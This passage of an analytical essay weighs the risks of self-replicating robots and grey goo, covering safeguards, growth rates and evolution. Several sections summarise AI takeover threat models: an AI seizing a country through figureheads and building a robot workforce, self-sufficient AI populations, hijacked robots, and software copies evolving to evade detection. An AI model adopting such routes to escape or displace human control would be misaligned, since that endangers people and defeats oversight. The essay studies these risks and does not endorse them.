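A defender can reply that a machine too simple to understand a threat couldn't plan around one either. In a 2012 discussion on the spaceflight blog Centauri Dreams, a reader called Eniac argued that self-replicating machines without intelligence would be neither malicious nor benevolent, and so "quite harmless". Eniac made an exception for machines with malevolent creators. This is a short version of the pest argument, and another reader replied that cancers and viruses have no intentions either. The comparison shows that something without intentions can still do harm, though it doesn't prove that robots would be as bad as cancer.

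A better reply is that nobody needs to bargain with a machine that can be switched off. The factories in "Autofac" keep going until someone orders them to stop, but under the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle recommend, machines would stop copying themselves if they lost contact with the transmitter. This safeguard could prevent a great many accidents. It would not stop people who want a weapon, because they would leave it out, and it would protect against careless builders only if someone made them use it.

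### Nearly every copy has to go

A population of replicators that loses 99.9 per cent of its members recovers in about ten doubling times if it still has resources, whereas an army that loses the same share of its drones is in serious trouble until a factory replaces them. Destroying all but one in a million replicators would delay their recovery by only about ten more doubling times.

Searching that thoroughly can itself do damage. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned that cleaning up a single outbreak of grey goo would be expensive and might badly disrupt the area. It was especially concerned about goo in the air and the oceans.

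A defender can answer that people can live with a pest without eradicating it, as long as they keep its numbers down. This is a fair point about robots that steal electricity, since ten of them in a city are a small problem. It works less well if even a few robots are dangerous, or if the population doubles so fast that controlling it takes up everyone's time.

Freitas and Merkle prefer the comparison with fire, which also spreads by itself. People fight a pan fire with an extinguisher, a hotel fire with sprinklers and fire engines, and a forest fire with bulldozers, helicopters and air tankers. The same measures work whether the fire was an accident or arson, so the comparison suits the argument that copying is dangerous whoever starts it. But people developed these defences through long experience with mostly small fires, and they know what puts a fire out. Fires are also easy to find,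 and they end when their fuel runs out.

Drexler had suggested an active shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy thought the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because nothing could prevent it from attacking the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant giving up some technologies and even some lines of research. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. By his account, the government had realised that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so making them would mostly help future enemies.

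Freitas and Merkle reply that a ban on research would fail and would hold back responsible people who might otherwise develop defences. This is a serious objection to banning the whole field, but a weaker one to banning only the dangerous machines, and Freitas and Merkle want that ban too. By late 2003 Joy had moved some way towards their position, saying that the technologies would not stop themselves and that people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start".

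### Copies may drift away from the design

In a talk to a Cambridge debating society around 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described how this could happen. He imagined a machine that could learn and could also "make others like itself". Its descendants might vary slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same argument about AI software, where copies better at evading detection would replace the others. Joy gave the example of malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which became resistant to the insecticide DDT when people tried to wipe them out with it.

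Defenders answer that a machine, unlike a mosquito, can check its own blueprint. Eniac proposed five independent checks on every copy, each of which would miss an error at most once in a hundred times, so all five would miss the same error at most once in ten billion. That figure holds if the checks are independent, but a design fault common to all five could make them all miss the same error. Eniac also argued that a random change to a program will nearly always just make it crash, which is probably the stronger point.

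The case against replicators does not depend on whether machines would evolve. If the original design is dangerous, accurate copies of it will be too. Drexler's artificial plants, for example, would crowd out real ones even if every copy were perfect.

### Harm without hostility

Self-replicating robots could do harm without being hostile. The pest argument holds that stray robots would not become attackers, because attacking people does not help a robot to leave copies. Even if that is true, Drexler's plants would still ruin the land by taking light that other plants need. The factories in "Autofac" exist to supply people with goods, but they have already used up half a dozen basic minerals, and their search teams are looking for the last scraps. Each factory keeps to its own area, as its designers intended, but nothing limits the network as a whole.

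A self-replicating robot can do harm by attacking people or by using up something that people or other living things depend on. It can do the second without having any aim concerning people, and it may have no way of detecting that they exist.

The argument that stray robots would be peaceful does not rule this out, and if anything makes it more likely. It assumes that selection favours whatever helps a robot make more copies, such as finding power and material. The same selection should make the robots very good at taking things.

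Robots could also deprive people of resources without getting out of control. Joy quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined fully automated companies competing for matter, energy and space in a completely free market. They would drive up prices until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec compared this to northern mammals displacing almost all the southern marsupials after a land bridge joined North and South America, largely by being slightly more efficient. He thought governments could prevent people from being displaced for a long time by taxing the robots' output. That would protect people, but only if the robots had owners who paid the tax.

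Science News Explores uses a more familiar example, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which is so powerful that it turns the whole Earth into paperclips and the machines that make them. The example shows clearly that a machine can consume everything without being hostile, but it fits awkwardly here because the machine has to be extraordinarily capable. Drexler's plants show the same thing and need only about as much intelligence as a weed.

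Defenders of the pest view can best reply that a robot made of steel and silicon has no use for grass or fish, so it would mostly compete with people for scrap metal, ore and electricity. People own and watch over these things, so they would notice the losses and could lock up the scrap or cut off the electricity. This seems right for robots that operate in scrapyards, and it is a better argument than the one about hostility.

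It works less well for things that nobody guards. A robot that ran on sunlight would need open ground and would shade everything beneath its panels. Dyson's mineral collectors could spread across the sea floor for years before they inconvenienced anyone. Freitas and Merkle seem to recognise the problem, since they would ban replicators that compete with living things for resources.

Dyson's own solution was to send the machines to the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where he thought they could use rock and sunlight with no risk to the Earth's ecology. But in 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that self-reproducing space probes would spread unchecked through the galaxy, and that any sensible civilisation would decide against building them. They were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had taken the absence of such probes as evidence that there are no other civilisations.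 Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of copying than Tipler did, and that their conclusion depended on it.

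## The case that replication is the wrong thing to measure

The pest argument and the runaway argument both start with a machine that copies itself, but they differ on what happens next. A third view is that the danger depends on what a machine can do and on who or what directs it, and that its ability to copy itself is a poor guide to either.

### Hall's two factories

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall made this case with two imaginary factories in the Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*. Both are versions of a desktop factory that Drexler had helped design, which builds products out of tiny, precisely made blocks. The chemical factory takes in canisters of acetylene, a simple industrial gas, and perhaps a few other refined chemicals, then makes the blocks and assembles them. The block factory takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them.

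Hall estimates that the block factory does perhaps a tenth of what the chemical factory does, but the block factory is the one that can copy itself. It only puts blocks in the right places, so an engineer could probably design it to be made entirely of blocks, and then it could assemble another. The chemical factory contains specialised machinery for turning gas into blocks. A version that could also build that machinery would need about 100 times as much mechanism.

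The two factories can make exactly the same products, including a block factory, but neither can make a chemical factory. Hall asked which would be more useful to a government such as Iran's if it wanted to master nanotechnology and got hold of one of each. He thought it was obviously the chemical factory, and concluded that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

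The example is convincing about abuse. A government could fill a warehouse with block factories and still make nothing if its supplier stopped selling cassettes, whereas acetylene is easy to get because welders use it. A law that banned only self-replicating machines would ban the weaker factory and allow the stronger one.

Hall's comparison is much less convincing about accidents. As Hall says, someone has to buy the supplies for both factories, so neither could run away. The block factory is close to the "vitamin architecture" that Freitas and Merkle recommend as a safeguard, with the cassettes as the vitamin. People who fear runaway replication are thinking of a machine that copies itself from soil, air or scrap, which Hall's comparison does not include. If it did, the ability to copy would matter a great deal. The example shows only that copying is a poor measure of danger unless one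 also knows what the machine makes its copies from.

### Replicators that anyone could scrap

Another version of the argument covers machines that find their own materials. To copy itself from rock and rubble, a robot would need most of what a speck of grey goo would need, along with instruments to identify nearby elements and a way to decide what to do.

A robot's decision-making could be very simple. Suppose its only instruction is to travel one kilometre west, build a copy and repeat. A cosmic ray changes the kilometre to a metre in one robot's instruction, so its descendants form a dense column. Another robot has a faulty compass, and its descendants head north towards a town. The densely packed robots would gain an advantage from their shorter trips, but probably a small one, since building a robot out of ore would take far longer than driving a kilometre.

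These robots are out of control, but they are also stupid. Anyone could switch one off and sell it for parts. On this argument, replicators would threaten humanity as a whole only if they could outwit the people trying to stop them. Engineers might give them that ability, or they might evolve it, as the ancestors of human beings did. Grey goo would then be one case of the wider problem of making AI systems do what people want, and solving that problem would also make the replicators safe.

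This argument works best for robots that are large, slow and few. Nobody could round up replicators that spread like mould and sell them for parts. A replicator that needed only carbon dioxide, water and sunlight would find them over much of the planet and need no intelligence to use them. Something a little like this may have happened about 49 million years ago, when a floating fern called Azolla spread across the Arctic Ocean and took up enough carbon dioxide to help cool the Earth. That took hundreds of thousands of years, so it illustrates the potential effects of mindless growth better than its speed.

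A defender can answer that mindless replicators might cause a catastrophe but could not destroy a society that still had some resources and was fighting back. That is plausible, but the defender has then conceded most of what is needed to support the runaway view. A machine that ruined a continent's farmland would be worth preventing even if humanity survived.

A replicator also doesn't need to be intelligent to be dangerous. Most computer viruses aren't; a person worked out how to break into a certain kind of computer, and the virus repeats the method wherever it can. Similarly, a robot with no more intelligence than an ant could hide in dark corners, copy itself quickly and spread before anyone noticed, if a clever person designed it to. This supports the claim that it matters who directs a machine, but it also shows that the director can do all the thinking in advance and then rely on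 the machine to copy itself.

### Replication as industry

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* is an essay that works out what an AI would need if it wanted to get rid of people. AI runs on chips and electricity, and people make the chips and keep the power stations going. An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. To outlast people, it would need robots to run the mines, power stations and factories, including the factories that make robots.

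The essay leaves out superintelligence and microscopic machines because many people find both improbable. In its scenario, an AI takes control of one country through human figureheads, spends about a year building a robot workforce there, and then attacks everyone else. Humanoid robots are used to operate machines, not as weapons. Robots build more robots, and the hardest part is making the chips.

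In this scenario the robot industry as a whole copies itself, so no single robot has to be able to. It is much like the American factories that Freitas and Merkle count as a replicator, but without the workers. Guarding against it is therefore very different from guarding against an infestation. According to the essay, the industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy, would be most vulnerable while it was growing, and could be difficult to hide. A year seems very little time for that much growth, especially in secret.

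Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, described a similar threshold in January 2026. She calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after the sudden death of every human. The AI systems would have to repair whatever wore out, and to grow they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build power stations to run the chips.

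Nothing like this exists yet. In a later post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pointed out that output in every major part of the economy would still fall to zero without people. Farms have far more machinery than a thousand years ago, but all of it would stand idle if there were no people.

Cotra's work also suggests that the number of people the machines still need is a better measure than copying. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guessed that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). She would like someone to work out the number properly and track it as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might get by with a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

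The two disagree about how soon it could reach zero. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains. Lee is more worried about their hands, and about bodies that need repair after a few days' use. He also expects people to keep doing the last one per cent of many jobs. Those jobs are spread across distant places, and someone needed at a mine in Chile has to be there. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise predicts a stage in which AI directs human labourers before robots replace them.

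The infrastructure argument has a gap because it assumes that a hostile AI would want to survive. AI Impacts, a research group, agrees that an AI would be taking a risk if it killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain, but notes that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI also would not need a robot industry to take power. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could control the world while people still did key physical work. So the lack of robot-run mines protects people somewhat from an AI that aims to replace them, but much less from one that aims to rule them.

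Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a similar list of requirements in a different way, by trying with two colleagues to describe how an AI could cause human extinction. According to his Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that could bring it about, persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and carry on without people once society began to collapse. Copying is not on the list, and would matter only for the last requirement, if causing extinction took long enough for the machines to wear out.

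### RAND's capable robots

Vermeer also co-wrote the most detailed attempt to identify which robots are dangerous, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). It examines what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, took control of robots already in homes, streets and workplaces. It singles out robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run such an AI. The analysis does not consider whether the robots can reproduce.

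The danger comes from combining the three abilities. A robot with all three can do almost anything a person can, so anyone who takes it over can use it for almost anything. According to the paper, an attacker might be "one software update or hack away" from commanding very large numbers of such robots. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do very little by comparison.

The paper sorts the possible harm by who controls the robots. One criminal might use a hijacked robot to stalk or assault someone. An organised group could run a campaign of terror, and a hostile state could attack ports, fuel depots and roads all at once. The paper lists an AGI acting against its makers' wishes alongside hostile states as a possible attacker, and the robots would be equally dangerous under either. The paper leaves out robots that a country builds for its own army.

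The remedies follow from the same reasoning. Designers should give a robot only the abilities its job requires, so a robot that doesn't need to pick things up should have no hands. Robots might accept new software only while plugged in at an authorised station. Civilians should not be able to buy armed robots with AGI. Vermeer and colleagues admit that such limits have a drawback, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They also admit that people who want a dangerous robot may ignore the rules.

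For now the threat is mostly a forecast. The millions of robots in the paper include drones and self-driving cars, which cannot handle objects as a person can. Humanoid robots are far less common. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted just over 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to the industry site HumanoidMegaHub. A Chinese industry report counted more than 40,000 shipped from China alone in the first six months, and put China's share of the world total at 97 per cent (Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). The two counts presumably use different definitions. RAND warned in its paper that Chinese dominance of the market would add to the risk for the United States.

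The robots are also still clumsy. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory for robot safety, write that AI models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at handling tasks that are new to them. Much like RAND, they judge how dangerous a robot is by how sophisticated its AI is, how freely its body can move and how far it can act on its own. They do list self-replication as a risk, as an extreme case of robots building and maintaining other robots. They also list robots altering their own hardware to remove safeguards, and a few companies owning most of the world's robot labour.

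Hijacking robots is already possible. Fierce Network's *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat* describes leaked encryption keys that let one compromised robot infect others nearby. Such an attack makes no new robots, but it copies the attacker's program from one robot to the next. Copying is therefore more relevant to RAND's scenario than it first appears, because hijacking a million robots one at a time would take too long, and an attacker would want a program that spreads.

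### What this does to the other two views

If capability is what matters, the comparison with mosquitoes is weak. A self-replicating robot could have little intelligence, since bacteria copy themselves from raw materials with no mind, but builders would probably give their robots the most capable AI they had. The robots best able to survive without people would then also be among the hardest to trap.

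The runaway view has the opposite problem, because it can treat copying alone as dangerous. The Cornell cubes and Hall's block factories copy themselves and are harmless. Even a robot that could live off scrap would need a way to do damage or use up something people need before its numbers mattered.

Drexler's artificial plants are the hardest case for the third position. A single one could not move, handle objects or run an AI, and it would rank very low on RAND's criteria, but a billion of them could starve a country by shading its fields. Judging machines by what each one can do identifies robots that are dangerous individually but misses those that are dangerous only in large numbers.

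## Whether robots could multiply and evolve without human help

Stray robots could become numerous only if they kept copying themselves after people stopped supplying them. The pest view and the runaway view both assume this is possible. No robot has done it, so the evidence comes from parts lists, physics and simple arithmetic.

### What a robot in the open would have to find

A robot copying itself outdoors would need energy, refined materials and a few parts that are very hard to make.

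Energy is available everywhere, but rarely in the amounts a robot would need to copy itself quickly. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building microscopic machines out of carbon-rich materials would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram. If a 10-kilogram robot of metal and plastic needed about as much per kilogram, which is only a guess, each copy would take 1,000 megajoules, or about 280 kilowatt-hours. That is a little more electricity than a typical British home uses in a month. A robot plugged into a British wall socket could draw that much in four days.

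Sunlight is a far slower source of energy. By Freitas's figures, it provides at most about 10 megajoules per square metre over an eight-hour day, and a good solar panel turns roughly a fifth of that into electricity. Ordinary panels weigh about 11 kilograms per square metre, so a 10-kilogram robot that devoted half its weight to them would need about three years to collect the energy for one copy. Lighter panels would help, but robots that multiplied quickly would probably have to steal electricity or fuel, as proponents of the pest view expect. They would be easy to notice, because a million of them, each making a copy in a month, would draw nearly 400 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized power station produces.

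Scrap is a much better source of material than rock. Most rock is already fully oxidised and can release almost no energy, so a robot that dug up ore would need another source of energy for smelting. Living matter supplies both carbon and energy, which is why Freitas worried about machines that consume it. But he thought the highest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that consumed one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or road asphalt. He estimated that the world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic could carry the replicators from one road to the next.

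Self-replicating robots would also need parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares the parts in today's robots with what the world's factories make. Cameras and bearings are plentiful, with 7 billion and tens of billions made a year. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 of them. Current output of two common types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. A stray humanoid building copies of itself would have to take most of the gearboxes from other robots.

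A simpler robot on wheels might do without precision gearboxes, but it would still need motors and chips. It could salvage them from old washing machines and phones if it could recognise the ones that suited its design, remove them undamaged and get the chips to run its own program.

Lipson doesn't worry about runaway copying today because people have to make the parts. Robots might one day make parts from materials that other robots had collected, according to the Science News Explores article that reports his view. Lipson said people would then have a lot of questions to address.

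Even researchers who want robots to operate without people plan to start them off with supplies. *AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021), which shares its name with Dick's story, proposes a factory for places where people cannot easily go to make repairs, such as asteroids and the deep sea. The factory would design and build robots, send them out to explore, and recycle them into better ones, perhaps for decades. The robots could also bring back resources, but the factory would arrive with a stock of materials. Nitschke and Howard write that experiments have demonstrated the technologies it would need, though nobody has yet combined them into a working factory.

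### How the numbers grow, and what stops them

A population that doubles every T days grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t days. In a hypothetical case, a 10-kilogram robot that needs some parts from outside escapes and multiplies, and the population doubles every 30 days. After 20 doublings, or 600 days, there are just over a million robots, weighing about 10,000 tonnes in total.

Suppose each 10-kilogram robot can make or scavenge 95 per cent of its own mass. The other half a kilogram, made up of chips, motors and bearings, has to come from factories that people run. A million robots need about 500 tonnes of these parts. If people cut off the supply, the robots stop multiplying, however much scrap and electricity they can find.

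The robots would need half of those 500 tonnes in the last month, and somebody would surely notice 250 tonnes of missing parts. But the first thousand robots would need only half a tonne, spread over ten months, and a thief could move that in a van. The need for imported parts therefore protects well against a huge population but rather poorly against a small one. If the supply of parts continued but could not grow, the population would grow steadily instead of doubling. One tonne a day, for example, would be enough for only 2,000 new robots a day.

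People could also destroy the robots. A population that doubles every 30 days grows by about 2.3 per cent a day (ln 2 ÷ 30), so it shrinks if people destroy more than that each day. That is about 23 robots a day in a population of a thousand, and about 23,000 in a population of a million. If the population takes a year to double, destroying two in every thousand each day is enough.

Freitas derived a similar rule for defensive machines that do not copy themselves. They can hold a population of replicators steady if their total mass, divided by the replicators' total mass, is at least the time it takes to find and destroy one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If a defender weighs as much as a robot and needs an hour to find and destroy one, and a robot needs a month to copy itself, one defender can hold back about 700 robots. The hour is doubtful because robots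 get harder to find as they become rare, especially if the survivors are the ones that hide well.

### Freitas's limits on grey goo

Freitas's paper is still the most detailed estimate of how quickly replicators could consume the living world. He imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms, with two tiny arms and a simple computer, that could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If the copies never ran short of food and could spread instantly, the descendants of a single machine would consume all life on Earth in just over two hours.

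Self-replicating machines would take time to spread. Freitas assumed that they would drift at about 10 metres per second, roughly the speed of the wind, so machines released at one place would take about a month to spread around the world. Machines released at a million evenly spaced places could cover it in 40 minutes. The number of machines in the first release may matter little, but the number of places matters a great deal. This would give an attacker an advantage over a careless laboratory, because an accident would normally happen in one place.

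Heat sets a tighter limit. Building the copies releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of that energy only by radiating it into space. If the surface has temperature θ, measured in kelvin, the balance is

heat from copying + heat from the Sun = 4πR²εσθ⁴

where R is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. Faster copying means more heat per second and a hotter planet. To find the shortest possible time for the last doubling, which converts the remaining half of the biosphere, Freitas divided the energy it would release by the heat the Earth could shed beyond what it receives from the Sun:

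t = E / (4πR²εσθ⁴ − heat from the Sun)

He assumed 100 megajoules per kilogram and a surface that starts at about 8°C. The results, rounded, are:

| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | about 20 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | about 6 or 7 weeks |
| 100°C | about 12 days |

The last row is close to the limit, because at 100°C living things would boil before the machines could eat them. Freitas estimated that the whole process would take 20 months if it warmed the Earth by about 4°C, which he thought was about the least warming that climate scientists would notice immediately. His 20-month estimate looks too short, because by his own rule the stage in which heat limits the copying lasts about twice as long as the last doubling, or a little over three years.

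Replicators could avoid detection by working more slowly, but then plants would grow back. Freitas calculated that the machines would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth. Machines on the sea floor would also be detectable, because they would have measurably warmed the bottom water by the time they weighed 20,000 tonnes in total. At that point they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon in the ocean.

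Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect every scenario he examined early enough to respond. His own figures for one of them, grey dust, make this hard to accept. He imagined airborne machines, each less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, that ran on sunlight and built themselves almost entirely out of air. They would block 1 per cent of the sunlight after about 1.85 days, which instruments of the time could detect, and all of it after 2 days. Growth would slow once the machines began to shade one another, but not before it was dark, so there would be about three and a half hours to respond.

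Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would give an earlier warning. He also proposed that a million sites each launch 88 kilograms of defensive robots, which would carry pieces of a very fine net and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Nobody has built these defenses or the dust, and Freitas thought that making machines almost entirely from the elements in air would be very difficult. Still, his conclusion relies on people preparing in advance.

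It also depends on copying wasting a lot of energy. If machines needed only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas knew of no design that could do this, and a machine that had to digest every kind of living matter would probably be inefficient.

Robots in a scrapyard would copy themselves far too slowly for their heat to warm the planet, and people would notice them long before a satellite detected them.

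### Growth without loose replicators

Drexler's early designs relied on tiny machines copying themselves in huge numbers, because one tiny machine cannot make much. Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper on safe exponential manufacturing removed the need for this by proposing a factory with simple robot arms fixed inside it and a supply of purified materials. An arm taken out of the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket", according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. The early machines that engineers would need to develop such a factory would be tools, unable to work by themselves.

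A factory like this could still expand its capacity exponentially. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme called exponential assembly, in which tiny robot arms on two facing surfaces build more arms on the opposite surface. Starting from one arm, the number doubles repeatedly until both surfaces are full. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, so they cannot multiply anywhere else.

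In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Phoenix and Drexler wrote that engineers could design these factories to stay in one place, take nothing from their surroundings and never change through small mutations. They accepted that somebody could still build a dangerous free-living replicator, though it would be very difficult, and wanted governments to prohibit doing so.

### How fast robot-run industry could double

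Robots could also multiply without people if they ran the whole economy, from mines to robot factories. Several researchers have recently tried to estimate how fast such an economy could grow.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and put all their output into making more machines. He assumed that AI could do all the thinking work that people do and could therefore operate robots. Using United States government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and a method devised by von Neumann, he calculated that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. If half the output went to people, it would double in about 20 months.

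Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools for making them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. His tables describe American production in 2017, which companies had organised around human workers, so he thinks an economy designed for robots would grow considerably faster. He also left out the rising cost of mining scarcer minerals, which would slow growth.

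Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. He concludes that production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people would move from the automated jobs to the remaining ones. The same 5 per cent was a serious weakness in the invented example. Binder's economy can rely on people to do that work because they want it to grow, while stray robots would depend on people who wanted to get rid of them.

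Other researchers consider much faster growth. In the conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of Forethought discuss the case for doubling times of a week and the limits set by natural resources. They expect AI to direct human labourers first, followed by robots that can reproduce as an industry, and then manufacturing with atomic precision.

Today's factories take far too long to build for a robot industry to double every week. Denain and Rivière found that builders in China can finish a new factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, while Western countries usually take two years or more. To double weekly, a robot industry would have to build its factories at least 25 times as fast as the quickest builders do now, or use very different ones. Production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months up to 2025, but it reached only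 about 16,000 a year, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms takes about eight years to double.

Denain and Rivière's estimates leave out robots making robots, which they expect to speed up production only after a large number of capable robots are at work. Even if demand surged suddenly at the end of 2027, they think making more than 15 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would take unusual luck, though 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable.

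Binder's estimate is fairly reassuring about stray robots. If an entire automated economy needs a year to double, a few robots in a scrapyard, with no chip factory or steelworks, would probably need longer. Even if they doubled every year, one robot would take 20 years to become a million. This reasoning applies to large machines built roughly as they are today, because bacteria show that very small replicators can multiply much faster.

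### Whether the copies would evolve

Copying errors could in principle make robots better at surviving, and some people fear this more than the copying itself. Drexler argued that ordinary machines are badly suited to evolving. According to his summary, quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates sizeable changes in one part without matching changes in the others, and remains competitive after every such change.

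An animal's body can adjust to a change in one part. If a mutation lengthens a leg bone, the muscles, skin and blood vessels generally grow to fit. An engine can't adjust this way, so it jams if a mistake lengthens one rod. Improving the engine usually means changing several parts together, and chance is very unlikely to make all the right changes at once. Drexler called the two kinds of design "O-style", for organic, and "M-style", for mechanical. Freitas and Merkle report that he concluded engineers could build a machine that copies itself but cannot evolve.

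Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* makes the good objection that evolution changes the blueprint, and the body doesn't have to work until it is built. A robot made of rigid rods and gears could evolve if small changes to its blueprint often produced other working robots. Engineers already use design software that adjusts all the connected parts when one length changes. A robot that built its copies from that kind of blueprint would have something like an animal's ability to grow parts that fit each other, even though its finished body was rigid.

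Whether a robot could evolve also depends on how it was designed. Freitas and Merkle quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that organisms are easy to evolve because they evolved in the first place, whereas human designs "contain precise patterns that break easily". The exception is a machine designed with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes small changes and keeps the ones that work. Its design came from a long series of such changes, so further small changes may work too.

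Evolutionary roboticists design machines this way. Eiben and colleagues, who work in the field, warn that the adaptability, randomness and complexity of evolving systems severely weaken human control. They group the dangers under multiplication, maladaptation and domination. Drexler's argument about ordinary machines does not address this warning, because it concerns robots designed to reproduce and evolve.

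For now, robots evolve mostly in computer simulations. Eiben and colleagues note that the Cornell cubes made identical clones, so they had no differences to pass on. In a book chapter, Nitschke and Eiben wrote that, as of 2022, real robots did not seem able to reproduce and evolve. They cited a project in which Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robots in simulation and built only the best one. Iida's mother robot came closer because it built and tested every child, but the children could not build anything.

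The AutoFac proposal would go much further, with a factory that improves its robots' bodies and control programs together from one generation to the next. Nitschke and Howard place it between evolution towards a goal that people set and open-ended evolution, in which robots simply survive and spread. If the factory lost contact with its owners, its robots would already have blueprints suited to evolving, but they would still depend on that one factory, which people could find and shut down.

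Evolution would also be slow. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes can go through about 26,000 generations in a year, while a robot that copies itself every month goes through 12. A large robot population would contain more variants, which would partly make up for the slow pace. Still, chance errors seem less dangerous than a bad original design, at least for robots that engineers build in the usual way. Drexler's argument covers only chance changes, so it doesn't apply to a robot with a capable AI, which could deliberately change several parts together, as a human engineer does.

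### Safeguards, and who could leave them out

The Foresight Guidelines, which came out of workshops in 1999 and 2000, discourage designs that can evolve and recommend several ways of preventing it. Encrypting the blueprint is probably the best of these. In an ordinary blueprint, one wrong digit might make an arm a millimetre longer, which might turn out to be useful. With suitable encryption, a small error never produces a slightly different robot that still works. This directly answers the Foresight Institute's objection, because selection has no small variations to act on.

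According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines also recommend keeping records of where copies came from and running control wiring through the whole device so that its pieces cannot work separately. Developers would share the technology only with people who agreed to the rules, and insurers might charge them less. Most of this relied on companies complying voluntarily. Zyvex, the nanotechnology company where Freitas and Merkle worked, was the first to support the guidelines. Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious", but said people could relax them later.

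Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, adds methods that would suit larger robots. One is to make the smallest self-copying unit very big, perhaps a metre across, so that there are far fewer units that could go wrong. Another is to leave one step to a person, such as shovelling rock into a hopper or fitting a fuse in each finished robot, which in the invented example would mean fitting a million fuses. Sitaker admits that digging up raw material is the step most likely to damage things nearby, and so the step people would most like machines to do.

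He suggests using two types of robot that can each build only the other. A person could order any number of either type, but neither could multiply alone. Exponential growth would require both types, both programs and all the materials in the same place.

Sitaker also discusses the broadcast architecture, which engineers first suggested partly to save space inside very small robots. Memory is now cheap enough that a builder could easily store the whole program in each robot, so leaving it out would be a deliberate choice. A robot that could record the broadcasts might replay them later.

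A malicious builder could leave out almost all of these safeguards. Nothing would force an attacker to encrypt the blueprint, rely on a transmitter, set an end date, keep records or leave a step to a person, and they would have no reason to add an artificial "vitamin" that the robots could not find in nature. A careless builder might skip the same things to save money. The safeguards therefore mostly protect against accidents by responsible people. To guard against everyone else, Freitas recommended watching for heat with infrared satellites and developing defences in advance. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves outside a computer simulation.

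An attacker could not eliminate the waste heat from copying, though a slow replicator might keep it low enough to hide. For now, an attacker would also need factory-made chips, motors and bearings. They could stockpile enough for the first thousand robots, but the robots would stop multiplying when the stockpile ran out. Engineers who want self-copying factories in space, such as Ellery with his 3D-printed motors, are trying to remove that dependence, because a factory on the Moon is much less useful if somebody has to keep sending it parts.

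## How much harm real pests do

Mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, except possibly humans, so comparing stray robots to mosquitoes is less reassuring than the people who make the comparison intend.

### Deaths from mosquitoes and deaths from people

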